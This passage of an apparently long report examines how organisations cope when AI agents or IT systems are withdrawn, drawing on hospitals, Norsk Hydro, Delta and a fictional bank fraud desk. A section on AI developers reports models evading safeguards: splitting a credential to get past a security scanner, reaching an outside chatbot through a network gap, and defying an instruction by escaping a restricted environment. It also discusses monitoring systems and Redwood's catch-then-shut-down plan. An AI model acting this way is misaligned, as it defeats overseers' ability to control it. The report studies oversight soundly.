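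Other research supports this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles first without AI, then with the option to ask it for help, and then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round. People asked more often when help cost them less. At work, an agent's help costs an employee almost nothing, and an agent that finishes the whole task leaves the employee even less to practise than a chat assistant does.

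While the AI is running, a manager may not notice which staff have kept their skills. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and compared their online records with their entry to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. Programmers who use AI to support their practice can produce the same work as those who use it to avoid practising, but Yao's results suggest that these contests tend to admit the first group and exclude the second. A bank would likewise learn little about its investigators' unaided ability by counting the alerts they clear with the agent's files.

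Nobody yet knows how common this loss is across the economy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that data on everyday AI use, which cover many more people, don't show what those people have learned.

### Three ways to lose a skill

An organisation can lose the ability to work without its agent because existing staff get out of practice, new staff never learn, or experienced staff leave. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, a refresher course is designed for people who once knew the job, and training current staff won't stop an experienced investigator from retiring.

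| Loss | At the fraud desk | Remedy | What these studies cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing staff lose practice | Investigators no longer gather evidence themselves | Regular work without the agent | Conflicting results for doctors, and weak cognitive skills among pilots |
| New staff never learn | Recruits have only ever seen prepared files | Training without the agent before they start using it | Short experiments, mostly on programming and puzzles |
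| Experienced staff leave | Twelve investigators have retired or moved to mortgages | Incentives to stay, agreements to return, records of past decisions | Not measured |

One reason experienced people might want to leave, according to Bainbridge, is that watching a machine is very boring but very responsible work. At one plant, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control.

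The last two losses can add up even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose three experienced investigators leave the fraud desk each year, and the bank replaces them with recruits who have always worked with the agent. After five years, half of the 30-person team has never reviewed an alert from scratch. If veterans can clear 12 alerts a day without the agent but recruits can clear only 6, the team can clear 270 a day instead of 360. A skills test in the first year would have shown no problem.

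### How much practice is enough

There is no agreed interval for practice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impractical. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots could legally go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they wanted to fly by instruments, which demands more thought. These limits don't measure how fast people forget.

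Four months without flying weakened cognitive skills in the 1971 experiment, so practising once a quarter seems a sensible starting point for the fraud desk. The investigators may be able to go longer between sessions because they work on hard cases every day. The bank could adjust the interval after a few of the AI-off drills that EthicAI proposes.

The content of practice also matters. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. The fraud desk could do this cheaply by giving investigators old alerts with the outcome hidden, including some unusual frauds. These exercises would not cover a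 type of fraud that nobody had seen before.

None of these studies measured how quickly people regain a lost skill. The bank could find out by running a drill for a whole week instead of a day. Suppose each investigator clears 7 alerts on Monday and one more each day after that, reaching 11 on Friday. The team would clear 1,350 alerts over the week, but 1,750 would arrive at 350 a day, leaving a backlog of 400. Even once each investigator was back to 12 a day, the team would clear only 10 more alerts a day than arrived, so the backlog would take another 40 working days to clear. An exit plan that assumed full speed from the first morning would not account for this backlog.

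### When losing the old skill is harmless

AI can also improve people's skills, as it may have done for the better doctors in Japan. This seems most likely when people already know the work or use AI to understand it. But people can also perform better with AI without becoming more skilled. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do more data science with AI, but only while they had it. The study's researchers called the AI an "exoskeleton". The fraud investigators learn even less from the 3,400 alerts that the agent closes without them, unless they go back and review some.

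It could also make sense to let a skill decline. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave some of the searching to AI can give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with the AI off.

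Bainbridge argued that people don't need to be able to take over a process if stopping it is simple and cheap, because it can stop automatically. An agent that books meeting rooms is an easy example. People might not need to be able to take over a harder task either, if another system could do so at once and was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Some failures happen too fast for any person to help. Bainbridge thought processes that can fail this way needed a reliable automatic response, and that without one, nobody should build them if the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

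The fraud desk fails this test because payments start to pile up within hours and a second agent may share the first one's faults. Even a bank with an excellent replacement ready would need a few people who can judge an alert without an agent's help, because it can test a new agent only on cases where somebody knows the right answer.

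## How do hospitals, airlines and factories work when their systems fail?

An investigator who remembers how to review an alert still can't do it without the customer's payment history. An organisation that goes back to manual work needs records, forms and enough people, as well as skill. Hospitals, factories and airlines have had to work manually, sometimes for months, after losing ordinary software.

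### How a hospital goes back to paper

Most hospitals keep patients' histories, test results and prescriptions in an electronic record, and they plan for the hours when it is unavailable. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the US government office for health information technology, recommends that each ward keep enough blank paper forms to care for its patients for at least eight hours, including forms for ordering medicines, blood tests and scans. Staff look up histories in a read-only copy of the record, which the hospital should ideally update every hour and test every week. New patients get temporary numbers. Runners can carry orders and samples around the building. Once the electronic record is working again, staff enter the paper records and match the temporary numbers to the permanent ones.

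The guide's plan is also meant to work without the failed system. Every ward has the instructions on paper, managers spread the news by phone rather than email, and staff know the login for the read-only copy in advance. Because many hospitals employ people who have never worked on paper, the guide recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year.

A prepared hospital unit can cope reasonably well with a short outage. In an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), Lalmahomed, West and colleagues describe an eight-hour failure in an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London. Care continued because the unit had charts that staff could open offline or print, and a plan for switching to paper. Staff took longer to work out what had failed, partly because the hospital had no general continuity plan.

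Many outages last longer than that. In a 2014 survey of nearly 60 US institutions, summarised by the government information service ASPR TRACIE, 70% had lost access to their records for more than eight hours at least once in three years.

Long failures can kill people. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems and demands payment to restore them. It compares the 163 US hospitals affected with others in the same state but outside the local area. According to the abstract of the final version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths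 rose by 34–38%. If three in a hundred of them would normally have died, about four did.

McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at the nearby hospitals that took in most of the displaced patients. A hospital can send new patients elsewhere, but moving patients already in treatment is much harder.

### London's blood tests

On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack affected almost all of Synnovis's IT systems, according to SYNLAB (2024), which owns Synnovis jointly with two NHS trusts (public bodies that run hospitals or other health services). The laboratory machines had trouble identifying samples, and results no longer went out electronically, so staff did much of this work on paper.

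Synnovis normally handled about 10,000 samples a day from family doctors. According to The Independent's *Thousands of blood test samples set to be destroyed after NHS cyberattack*, it told them it could now manage at most 400 and asked them to request only critical tests. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) tracks the recovery, from which these are selected weeks:

| Week in 2024 | Laboratory capacity | Planned procedures postponed | Hospital appointments postponed |
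|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 8–14 July | 54% | 71 | 1,028 |
| 22–28 July | 67% | 52 | 1,074 |
| 5–11 August | 85% | 13 | 53 |
| 12–18 August | 100% | 3 | 29 |

The hospitals seem to have given priority to operations. By the end of June they were postponing far fewer procedures, even though they had only about half their usual laboratory capacity. Some of the fall may reflect fewer bookings. Outpatients waited longer, as the hospitals postponed more than 1,000 appointments a week until late July.

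Only the earliest figures are much use for judging manual work. Synnovis was rebuilding more than 60 linked systems at the same time, according to SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* (2024), and new software had already raised capacity by 1 July. The first week's figure of 10% is probably the closest to what people could do largely by hand, and the NHS reserved half of that for the two main hospital trusts.

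The laboratories couldn't match donated blood to individual patients, so the hospitals fell back on O-type blood, which suits most people. This used up blood that other hospitals needed, and The Record's *Ransomware attack continues to disrupt healthcare in London nearly two years later* (2026) reports that it left stocks in what officials called a "very fragile position".

In all, the two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025) reports nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which harmed patients. The harm was severe in one case, moderate in 14 and minor in 155. King's College Hospital also recorded a death that a late blood test had contributed to, but said it could not determine whether the attack had directly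 affected the outcome.

It isn't entirely clear when the disruption ended. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), services were fully back by December 2024. But The Record found that South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, was still using paper in 2026. By January of that year, the trust estimated that 161,560 test reports had reached patients' records late, and it had logged 122 safety incidents involving wrong, missing or delayed results. The regional health board said most of the affected organisations had recovered, so both accounts may be broadly right, since services can recover overall while one trust still copies results by hand.

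### Norsk Hydro's ring binder

Ransomware struck the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. The company shut down its whole network and put a handwritten warning at its main entrance because nobody could print one. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, two Hydro executives explain that most factories could keep running for a while because their machinery did not depend directly on the network, but staff could no longer see who had ordered what.

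The hardest-hit division, which shapes aluminium into parts for customers, was at half its capacity two days later, according to Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019). Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27* shows that the division had reached 70–80% by that date, though its building-products business was at only 20%. The company's other four divisions were producing normally, two of them with more manual work than usual. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* reports that most output was normal or nearly normal, but invoices and financial reports were late. The executives said that, for most of the group, it was like working without computers or mobile phones for six to eight weeks.

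Some sites recovered quickly because somebody had kept paper copies. At a tube plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, a sales manager who distrusted the IT system printed all the orders every Monday. The attack came on a Tuesday, so the plant carried on almost as normal. In Hamburg, staff had an emergency plan and a printed list of 16,000 spare parts, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Elsewhere, people searched wastepaper baskets for customers' details.

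Hydro also found that it had automated some machines so thoroughly that no current employee had run them by hand. Retired workers came back and offered to help. Halvor Molland, the company's head of communication, thought newspapers exaggerated when they credited the pensioners with saving Hydro, but the company concluded that it should restore some manual controls.

Hydro had rehearsed a cyberattack, so staff knew how to mobilise quickly, but the company had not imagined one on this scale. Its documented losses exceeded 800 million Norwegian kroner, roughly $90 million at the time.

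### Why Delta took longer than its rivals

On Friday 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Several US airlines had to stop flying. Most recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. American had only 51 cancellations on its main network that Saturday, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta*.

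Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled 1,160 flights on the Monday alone, almost 30% of its schedule, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200. Delta did not fully return to normal until Thursday. The US government estimated that the cancellations had affected half a million passengers, and Delta later claimed losses of more than $500 million in a lawsuit against CrowdStrike.

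Delta had more to repair than its rivals. It said that 60% of its most important applications, including backup systems, ran on Windows, so the CrowdStrike update could disable both an application and its backup. Staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. SecurityWeek's *Most Airlines Except One Are Recovering From the CrowdStrike Tech Outage* reports that on the fourth day Delta was still trying to fix the program that assigns crews to flights.

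People can assign crews by hand, but not easily for a whole airline in the middle of a disruption. Suppose a pilot was due to fly from Atlanta to Boston and then to Detroit, but the first flight is cancelled. The flight to Detroit now needs another pilot who is in Boston, is qualified on that aircraft type and has enough legal working hours left. Taking a pilot from another flight leaves that flight short. Schedulers also have to know where everyone is, and after a day of cancellations many crew members are in the wrong city.

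Delta's figures imply about 3,900 flights that Monday. If a scheduler needed 15 minutes to staff each one, the job would take 975 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for about 120 people. Delta might have found that many people, but they would all have been assigning the same crews, so each decision could undo someone else's. An airline could probably schedule crews by hand for a much smaller timetable, with the same crew flying back and forth between two cities.

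Delta's unusual number of Windows servers makes it hard to say how much of the delay came from crew scheduling. An earlier failure at Southwest suggests that crew scheduling can matter a great deal. Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days in December 2022 (Fortune, 2024). A winter storm caused the first disruptions, but problems with a crew-scheduling system made the recovery unusually slow.

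### What made manual work possible

The organisations that coped best did less work and chose it carefully. Synnovis limited family doctors to critical tests and restored its systems in order of clinical importance. A list of essential work should cover more than the obvious emergencies. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 harms from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. They identified risks to people with strokes or serious injuries, and also to people with cancer or diabetes, whose care relies on digital systems and who can deteriorate quickly. The collection doesn't show how common each harm is, but it would help a hospital draw up its list. The fraud desk could also miss urgent cases if it reviewed the largest payments first, because a £20 payment to an electricity meter may be more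 urgent than a £2,000 deposit on a holiday.

People also need records they can read without the failed system. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its patients' contact details in a 2020 cyberattack, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*. Staff in its cancer department had to ask patients for their details when they turned up for already-cancelled treatments. A printed phone list would have spared some patients the trip. The fraud desk's equivalent would be a regularly updated copy of open alerts, recent payments and customers' phone numbers, stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent or its provider.

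Drills build each person's skill and can also show the organisation what else relies on the system. Straw and colleagues found accounts of door-access failures that stopped staff from giving life-saving treatment. Yet full rehearsals may be uncommon. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital, which the researchers believed was the first exercise of its kind at a large hospital in the country. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, is examining how hospitals prepare staff for losing electronic records and expects to report in spring 2027, according to its *Electronic patient record systems*.

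Manual work takes more people, and some of them need to be senior. *When all computers shut down* describes a general hospital that lost its computers and put a senior doctor at every station to decide whether each test or referral was worth the extra difficulty and risk. An organisation that is already stretched has few senior staff to reassign. Synnovis, for example, had a backlog of 70,000 tests to send to family doctors even before the attack.

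The plan for the backlog should separate work that can wait from work that can't. Hydro could send an invoice three weeks late. A blood sample deteriorates, so a patient whose sample isn't tested in time has to give another. A held payment may be either kind, since most customers can wait a day for a refund but a delayed house purchase might fall through. Someone also has to copy the paper records into the restored system, and South London and Maudsley warned that this could introduce errors or mix up patients.

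### How losing an agent is different

Without its agent, the fraud desk could clear 360 of its 4,000 daily alerts, or 9%, which is close to the 10% at which the London laboratories started. But the laboratories' capacity rose because Synnovis was rebuilding the systems it had lost. If the bank withdraws its agent for good, the desk's capacity won't recover without a replacement, so it could still be clearing only 9% of alerts in August.

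Hydro's experience is encouraging mainly for work that people used to do at a similar volume. Its retired workers had run those machines by hand, and the machines still shaped the metal once someone set the controls. The fraud agent, by contrast, does the work itself. Retired investigators could help judge difficult cases, but they might not recognise the latest scams, and none has worked at a desk that cleared 4,000 alerts a day.

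The bank can reduce its workload, whereas a hospital can't choose how many people fall ill. If managers have already agreed on how much extra fraud they are willing to risk, the bank can return to its old alert threshold within minutes, before calling in anyone. A company whose agent answers customers' calls can't reduce its workload this way, because the customers will keep calling.

A hospital can also keep ready-made forms in a cupboard, but the bank would first have to turn the agent's long prompt into a one-page checklist that a person can follow, and test it on real alerts.

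Fraud alerts are mostly independent, so twice as many investigators can clear about twice as many. Withdrawing an agent that plans delivery routes or nurses' shifts would leave a problem more like Delta's, in which every decision affects the next and extra people soon get in each other's way. The most useful fallback for such an agent may be a simple fixed timetable that the organisation has already tried, even if it covers only half the usual work.

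## Can an AI developer withdraw the agents that do its own work?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the agents that do their own work, whereas a bank that loses its fraud agent can look for another on the market. The developers' agents also help build the systems that monitor them and the models that will succeed them. A developer that stops trusting its best agent may therefore have to doubt some of the tools it would use to investigate. Both companies halted part of their work in 2026 after models misbehaved, which gives some evidence of how such a withdrawal might go.

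### How much of the work agents do

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures lines of code, not their quality. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its working software in May. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

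These figures imply very different degrees of dependence. If Anthropic lost its agents and went back to its 2024 pace, it would write an eighth of the code it writes now, which is nearly as steep a drop as the fraud desk's. But if agents make research less than twice as fast, research would still run at more than half its present speed without them. It may be slower than that, because engineers would have to maintain by hand all the code that agents had added.

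Nobody has measured this well. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence on research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress.

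Agents already do some research from start to finish. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April, nine copies of Claude worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting score and the target, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Results on one well-chosen problem are weak evidence about research in general, but a developer whose agents did this regularly would struggle to replace them with people.

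The checking is also partly automated. Anthropic uses Claude to review code, much of which Claude wrote. OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors and passes anything suspicious to increasingly sophisticated automated investigators. OpenAI expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). At the imaginary bank, by contrast, the people who recheck the fraud agent's decisions can do so without the agent.

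In one respect a developer is better placed than the bank, because most research can wait. Pausing a training run doesn't delay anyone's rent payment, and engineers can usually resume the run from a saved copy. The developer does lose time, which matters a great deal if its rivals carry on. It also has to keep its products working for customers, and if agents maintain that software too, it needs a fallback for those agents, just as the bank does.

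### What the developers have promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that company safety policies commonly include conditions for halting development. These conditions usually apply when a model gains a dangerous capability before the company has safeguards ready, which is different from discovering that a model many of its engineers are using is misbehaving.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern. It requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, "irrespective of deployment plans". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, noted that the framework did not yet specify what the company would do at that level. For models that could speed up AI research, the lower "High" level triggered only security controls. An internal safety group advises on safeguards,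 but OpenAI's leaders, who are also responsible for the company's schedule, make the decision.

OpenAI's more practical commitments came out of incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for long periods and gave to a limited number of staff. When a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI paused access, strengthened its monitoring and replayed some of the earlier misbehaviour to test the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of it than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. The company concluded that it needs "the ability to pause or roll back when needed".

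In August, OpenAI added a time limit: when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

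OpenAI has since built a central system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. This is safer, but it means an ordinary technical fault could also halt research.

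OpenAI has a time limit for stopping and has described tests of its safeguards. But neither its July post nor its August post names a fallback for the work, and a banking supervisor would send the plan back for that reason alone. OpenAI explains how it decided which research could restart, with safety research first, but not who or what did the work in the meantime.

Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. That system stops a single task, whereas withdrawing a model would affect everyone who uses it. The need for a withdrawal plan may be greatest with unreleased models, which can be both the most useful and the least tested. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic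 calls Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than the company's Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks, but it had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the safety reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. These reviews come before the use begins, which would also be a good time to write an exit plan, because the company does not yet depend on the model.

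### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law requires developers to follow the framework they publish, but it doesn't order anyone to withdraw a model. A developer that promised in its framework to stop using a model under certain conditions would therefore have a legal reason to keep the promise, though the same requirement may encourage developers to word such promises vaguely.

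New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly relies on frameworks and incident reports. The version the legislature first passed banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they judge a risk unacceptable, their response can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. But signing is voluntary, the company makes the judgement itself, and the EU's AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company applies the Californian and EU rules, covers internal models only in some cases.

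None of the three requires a developer to show how its work would continue without the model. Under DORA, a European bank has to do this for a critical software supplier, but the company that makes the software's AI model has no such duty for its own agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward). This documentation could easily include an exit plan and so fill part of the gap.

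### Would a developer give up a model it had caught?

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to manage untrustworthy AI, discusses what it calls the "catch-then-shut-down" plan in *Catching AIs red-handed*. Under this plan, a developer that catches its model trying to escape stops using the model. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the group, argued in 2024 that developers might not take even this seemingly minimal step.

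By the time a model is capable enough to be dangerous, it may also be doing much of the company's research, so giving it up would be extremely expensive. The evidence against it would probably be open to dispute, since a single escape attempt might be an odd accident of training. Someone would propose a quick fix and report that the behaviour had gone away. Others would point out that a rival was still using its own agents and might be less careful. Each of these points could persuade a reasonable manager, and together they could keep the model in use indefinitely. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* adds that a developer might keep using such a model even without a good justification, though it might also spend far more on reducing the danger.

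Some of this has already proved realistic. When Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings in August, the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, even though the dispute was only about a label. Competition has also affected written policy. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

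The best reply is that both companies did stop, at a time when both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public:

| Developer | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July 2026 | Staff access to the long-running model | Not stated |
| OpenAI, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, announced around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
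| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days |

OpenAI said its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also did not wait for its main competitor to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said, days before OpenAI announced its pause, that its own most capable models did not require one if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Within three weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

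A developer also has selfish reasons to stop. An agent that breaks rules is inside the company's network, close to its source code, and the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that outside companies could be harmed too. Employees can add to the pressure. More than 1,100 people at four leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary.

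So the claim that commercial pressure will always win looks wrong. But the harder case, withdrawing agents that staff depend on, has not come up. Most of these pauses affected training, and OpenAI's August post doesn't mention taking coding agents away from its engineers. The one model OpenAI did take away from staff was in limited use, so few people can have depended on it. The misbehaviour was also fairly forgivable. Nolan reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident, concluded that the agents were chasing a good score rather than pursuing a long-term scheme.

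Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause it described in July and for publishing the details. He also objected that developers now expect their models to be misaligned and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned use. On that view, OpenAI fixed the model because it wanted to use it, so its response is weak evidence of whether it would give up a model it couldn't fix.

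Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Such pacing would address Shlegeris's point about rivals, because a developer would lose less by stopping if its competitors had to stop too. It would not reduce the company's dependence on the model.

### Going back to the previous model

A developer's most obvious fallback is its previous model. The developer probably still has a copy, its engineers know how to work with it, and there is no supplier to negotiate with. If the previous model is four months old, the company would in principle be working as it did four months ago, which is a much smaller loss than going back to working without agents.

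Going back to an earlier model can also get rid of the problem. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model was working on a public contest whose instructions said to submit results to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and submitted them there. Earlier models had failed to find such a weakness and given up, so going back would have prevented this breach, although those models may have been just as willing but less able. Models from the same company also tend to share errors, so the developer should test the old model for the fault before relying on it.

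But going back to an older model doesn't undo what the newer one has done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, that used the method. The method was sound, so copying it did no harm, but a subtle mistake or a deliberate flaw could have spread the same way.

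There would be far more to check inside a company. Suppose agents write 80% of the code at an AI developer whose engineers now produce eight times as much code as they used to. For each day an engineer works, agents write as much code as the engineer once wrote by hand in 6.4 days. If people can review code ten times as fast as they once wrote it, checking a month of the agents' output would take every engineer nearly 13 working days. Anthropic's caveat about counting lines does little to reduce this work, because reviewers have to read the lines whether or not they were productive.

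The earlier model could do part of the review, but it might miss flaws that a more capable model had introduced. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Those bugs were presumably accidental, and flaws that a model had tried to hide would be harder to find.

A developer should first check the monitoring software and access controls, because it needs them to judge the rest, and then the tests it uses to decide whether a model is safe. Ordinary product code can wait longer, unless it handles customers' data. If the withdrawn model wrote training examples for its successor or graded the successor's answers, the developer also has to examine the successor. The developer may have to go back to a copy saved before that training began and repeat it, which could cost more than losing the withdrawn model.

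## What would a credible plan for one agent look like, and what would it cost?

The imaginary fraud desk could clear only 9% of its alerts by hand, so most of its options for withdrawing the agent were bad. Suppose a second bank has prepared better. Its agent reviews 6,000 fraud alerts a day. Each day, 45 investigators decide the cases the agent refers to them, and they regularly practise on raw alerts. This bank's alerts are simpler, taking a person about 12 minutes each instead of the first desk's 40, so each investigator can clear 40 alerts a day without the agent. All the numbers in the plan are illustrative.

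### The plan on one page

| Part | What the bank has decided |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Stop at once for a stolen login, a recorded check that the agent didn't make, or any action outside its permissions. Start a planned exit if it misses more than 1% of the frauds in a monthly test, or if the provider has under six months' cash |
| Decision-maker | The head of fraud operations, or the duty manager at night, can stop the agent alone. The chief operating officer decides within two days whether it comes back |
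| Tolerance | No more than 10,000 alerts waiting |
| Stop procedure | Block new tasks, find every copy and scheduled job, revoke logins, then settle unfinished cases from outside records. After a breach, revoke logins first |
| Replacement system | Another provider's agent on standby, which may need 60 days to take over all the work |
| Manual roster | 45 practised investigators from day one, and 60 retrained staff from other departments from day six |
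| Data access | An hourly copy of open alerts, payment histories and phone numbers that the provider doesn't control, with 105 logins ready |
| Contract terms | 90 days' notice, a named model, the return of the prompt, memory and logs, and continued service for 90 days if the bank wants it |
| Communications | Tell the supervisor on day one, text every customer whose payment is waiting, and open a separate phone line for fraud |
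| Tests | Practice every quarter, a week-long drill every year, and a test of the standby agent every six months |
| Review dates | January and July, and whenever alerts rise by 10%, the model changes or the agent gains a permission |

The headings largely follow the Prudential Regulation Authority's expectations for exit plans. US examiners have begun to look at similar matters. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for examiners. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that for more consequential uses, banks may document and test how they would suspend a system, continue the work and recover. It creates no enforceable requirements.

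The triggers include harmless breaches of permission because, as Galletti argues, an agent can cause trouble without failing. Suppose the agent gives itself access to the bank's payroll records to check where a customer works. It may reach the right answer about the alert, but it can now read every employee's salary.

An opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in a critical process "without making a phone call first". That person also needs current figures. On 2 May 2018, ten days after TSB's failed migration, its chief executive, Paul Pester, told MPs that he was not aware of long waits on the fraud line. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a later hearing, the committee's chair told him that waits on 2 May had been five times longer than normal and that callers had abandoned a third of calls. Pester replied that he had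 given the figures he had at the time. At the imaginary bank, the head of fraud operations should get hourly backlog figures directly from the alert system.

### How fast the backlog grows

Each evening's backlog is the previous evening's backlog plus the day's new alerts, minus the alerts that people cleared. It can't fall below zero:

B(t+1) = max(0, B(t) + arrivals − capacity)

In a hard case, the bank suspects the agent of misbehaviour and doesn't yet trust the standby agent either. For five days, the 45 practised investigators clear 1,800 alerts a day. The backlog grows by 4,200 a day and passes the limit of 10,000 after about 2.4 days. On day six, the 60 retrained staff join and clear 24 alerts each, or 1,440 a day. This brings the total to 3,240 a day, but the backlog still grows by 2,760 a day.

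The bank therefore has to reduce the work as well as add people. If fixed rules handle 3,300 low-risk alerts a day, only 2,700 are left for the staff.

| End of day | Alerts people can clear that day | Backlog without rules | Backlog with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 4,200 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 12,600 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 21,000 | 4,500 |
| 6 | 3,240 | 23,760 | 3,960 |
| 10 | 3,240 | 34,800 | 1,800 |
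| 14 | 3,240 | 45,840 | 0 |

With the rules, the backlog peaks at 4,500 and clears a little over eight days after the retrained staff join. If investigators take the oldest alerts first, no customer waits much more than 40 hours. But the bank can't switch the rules off on day 14, because without them the backlog would pass 10,000 again within four days. The rules and the borrowed staff have to stay until another system takes over.

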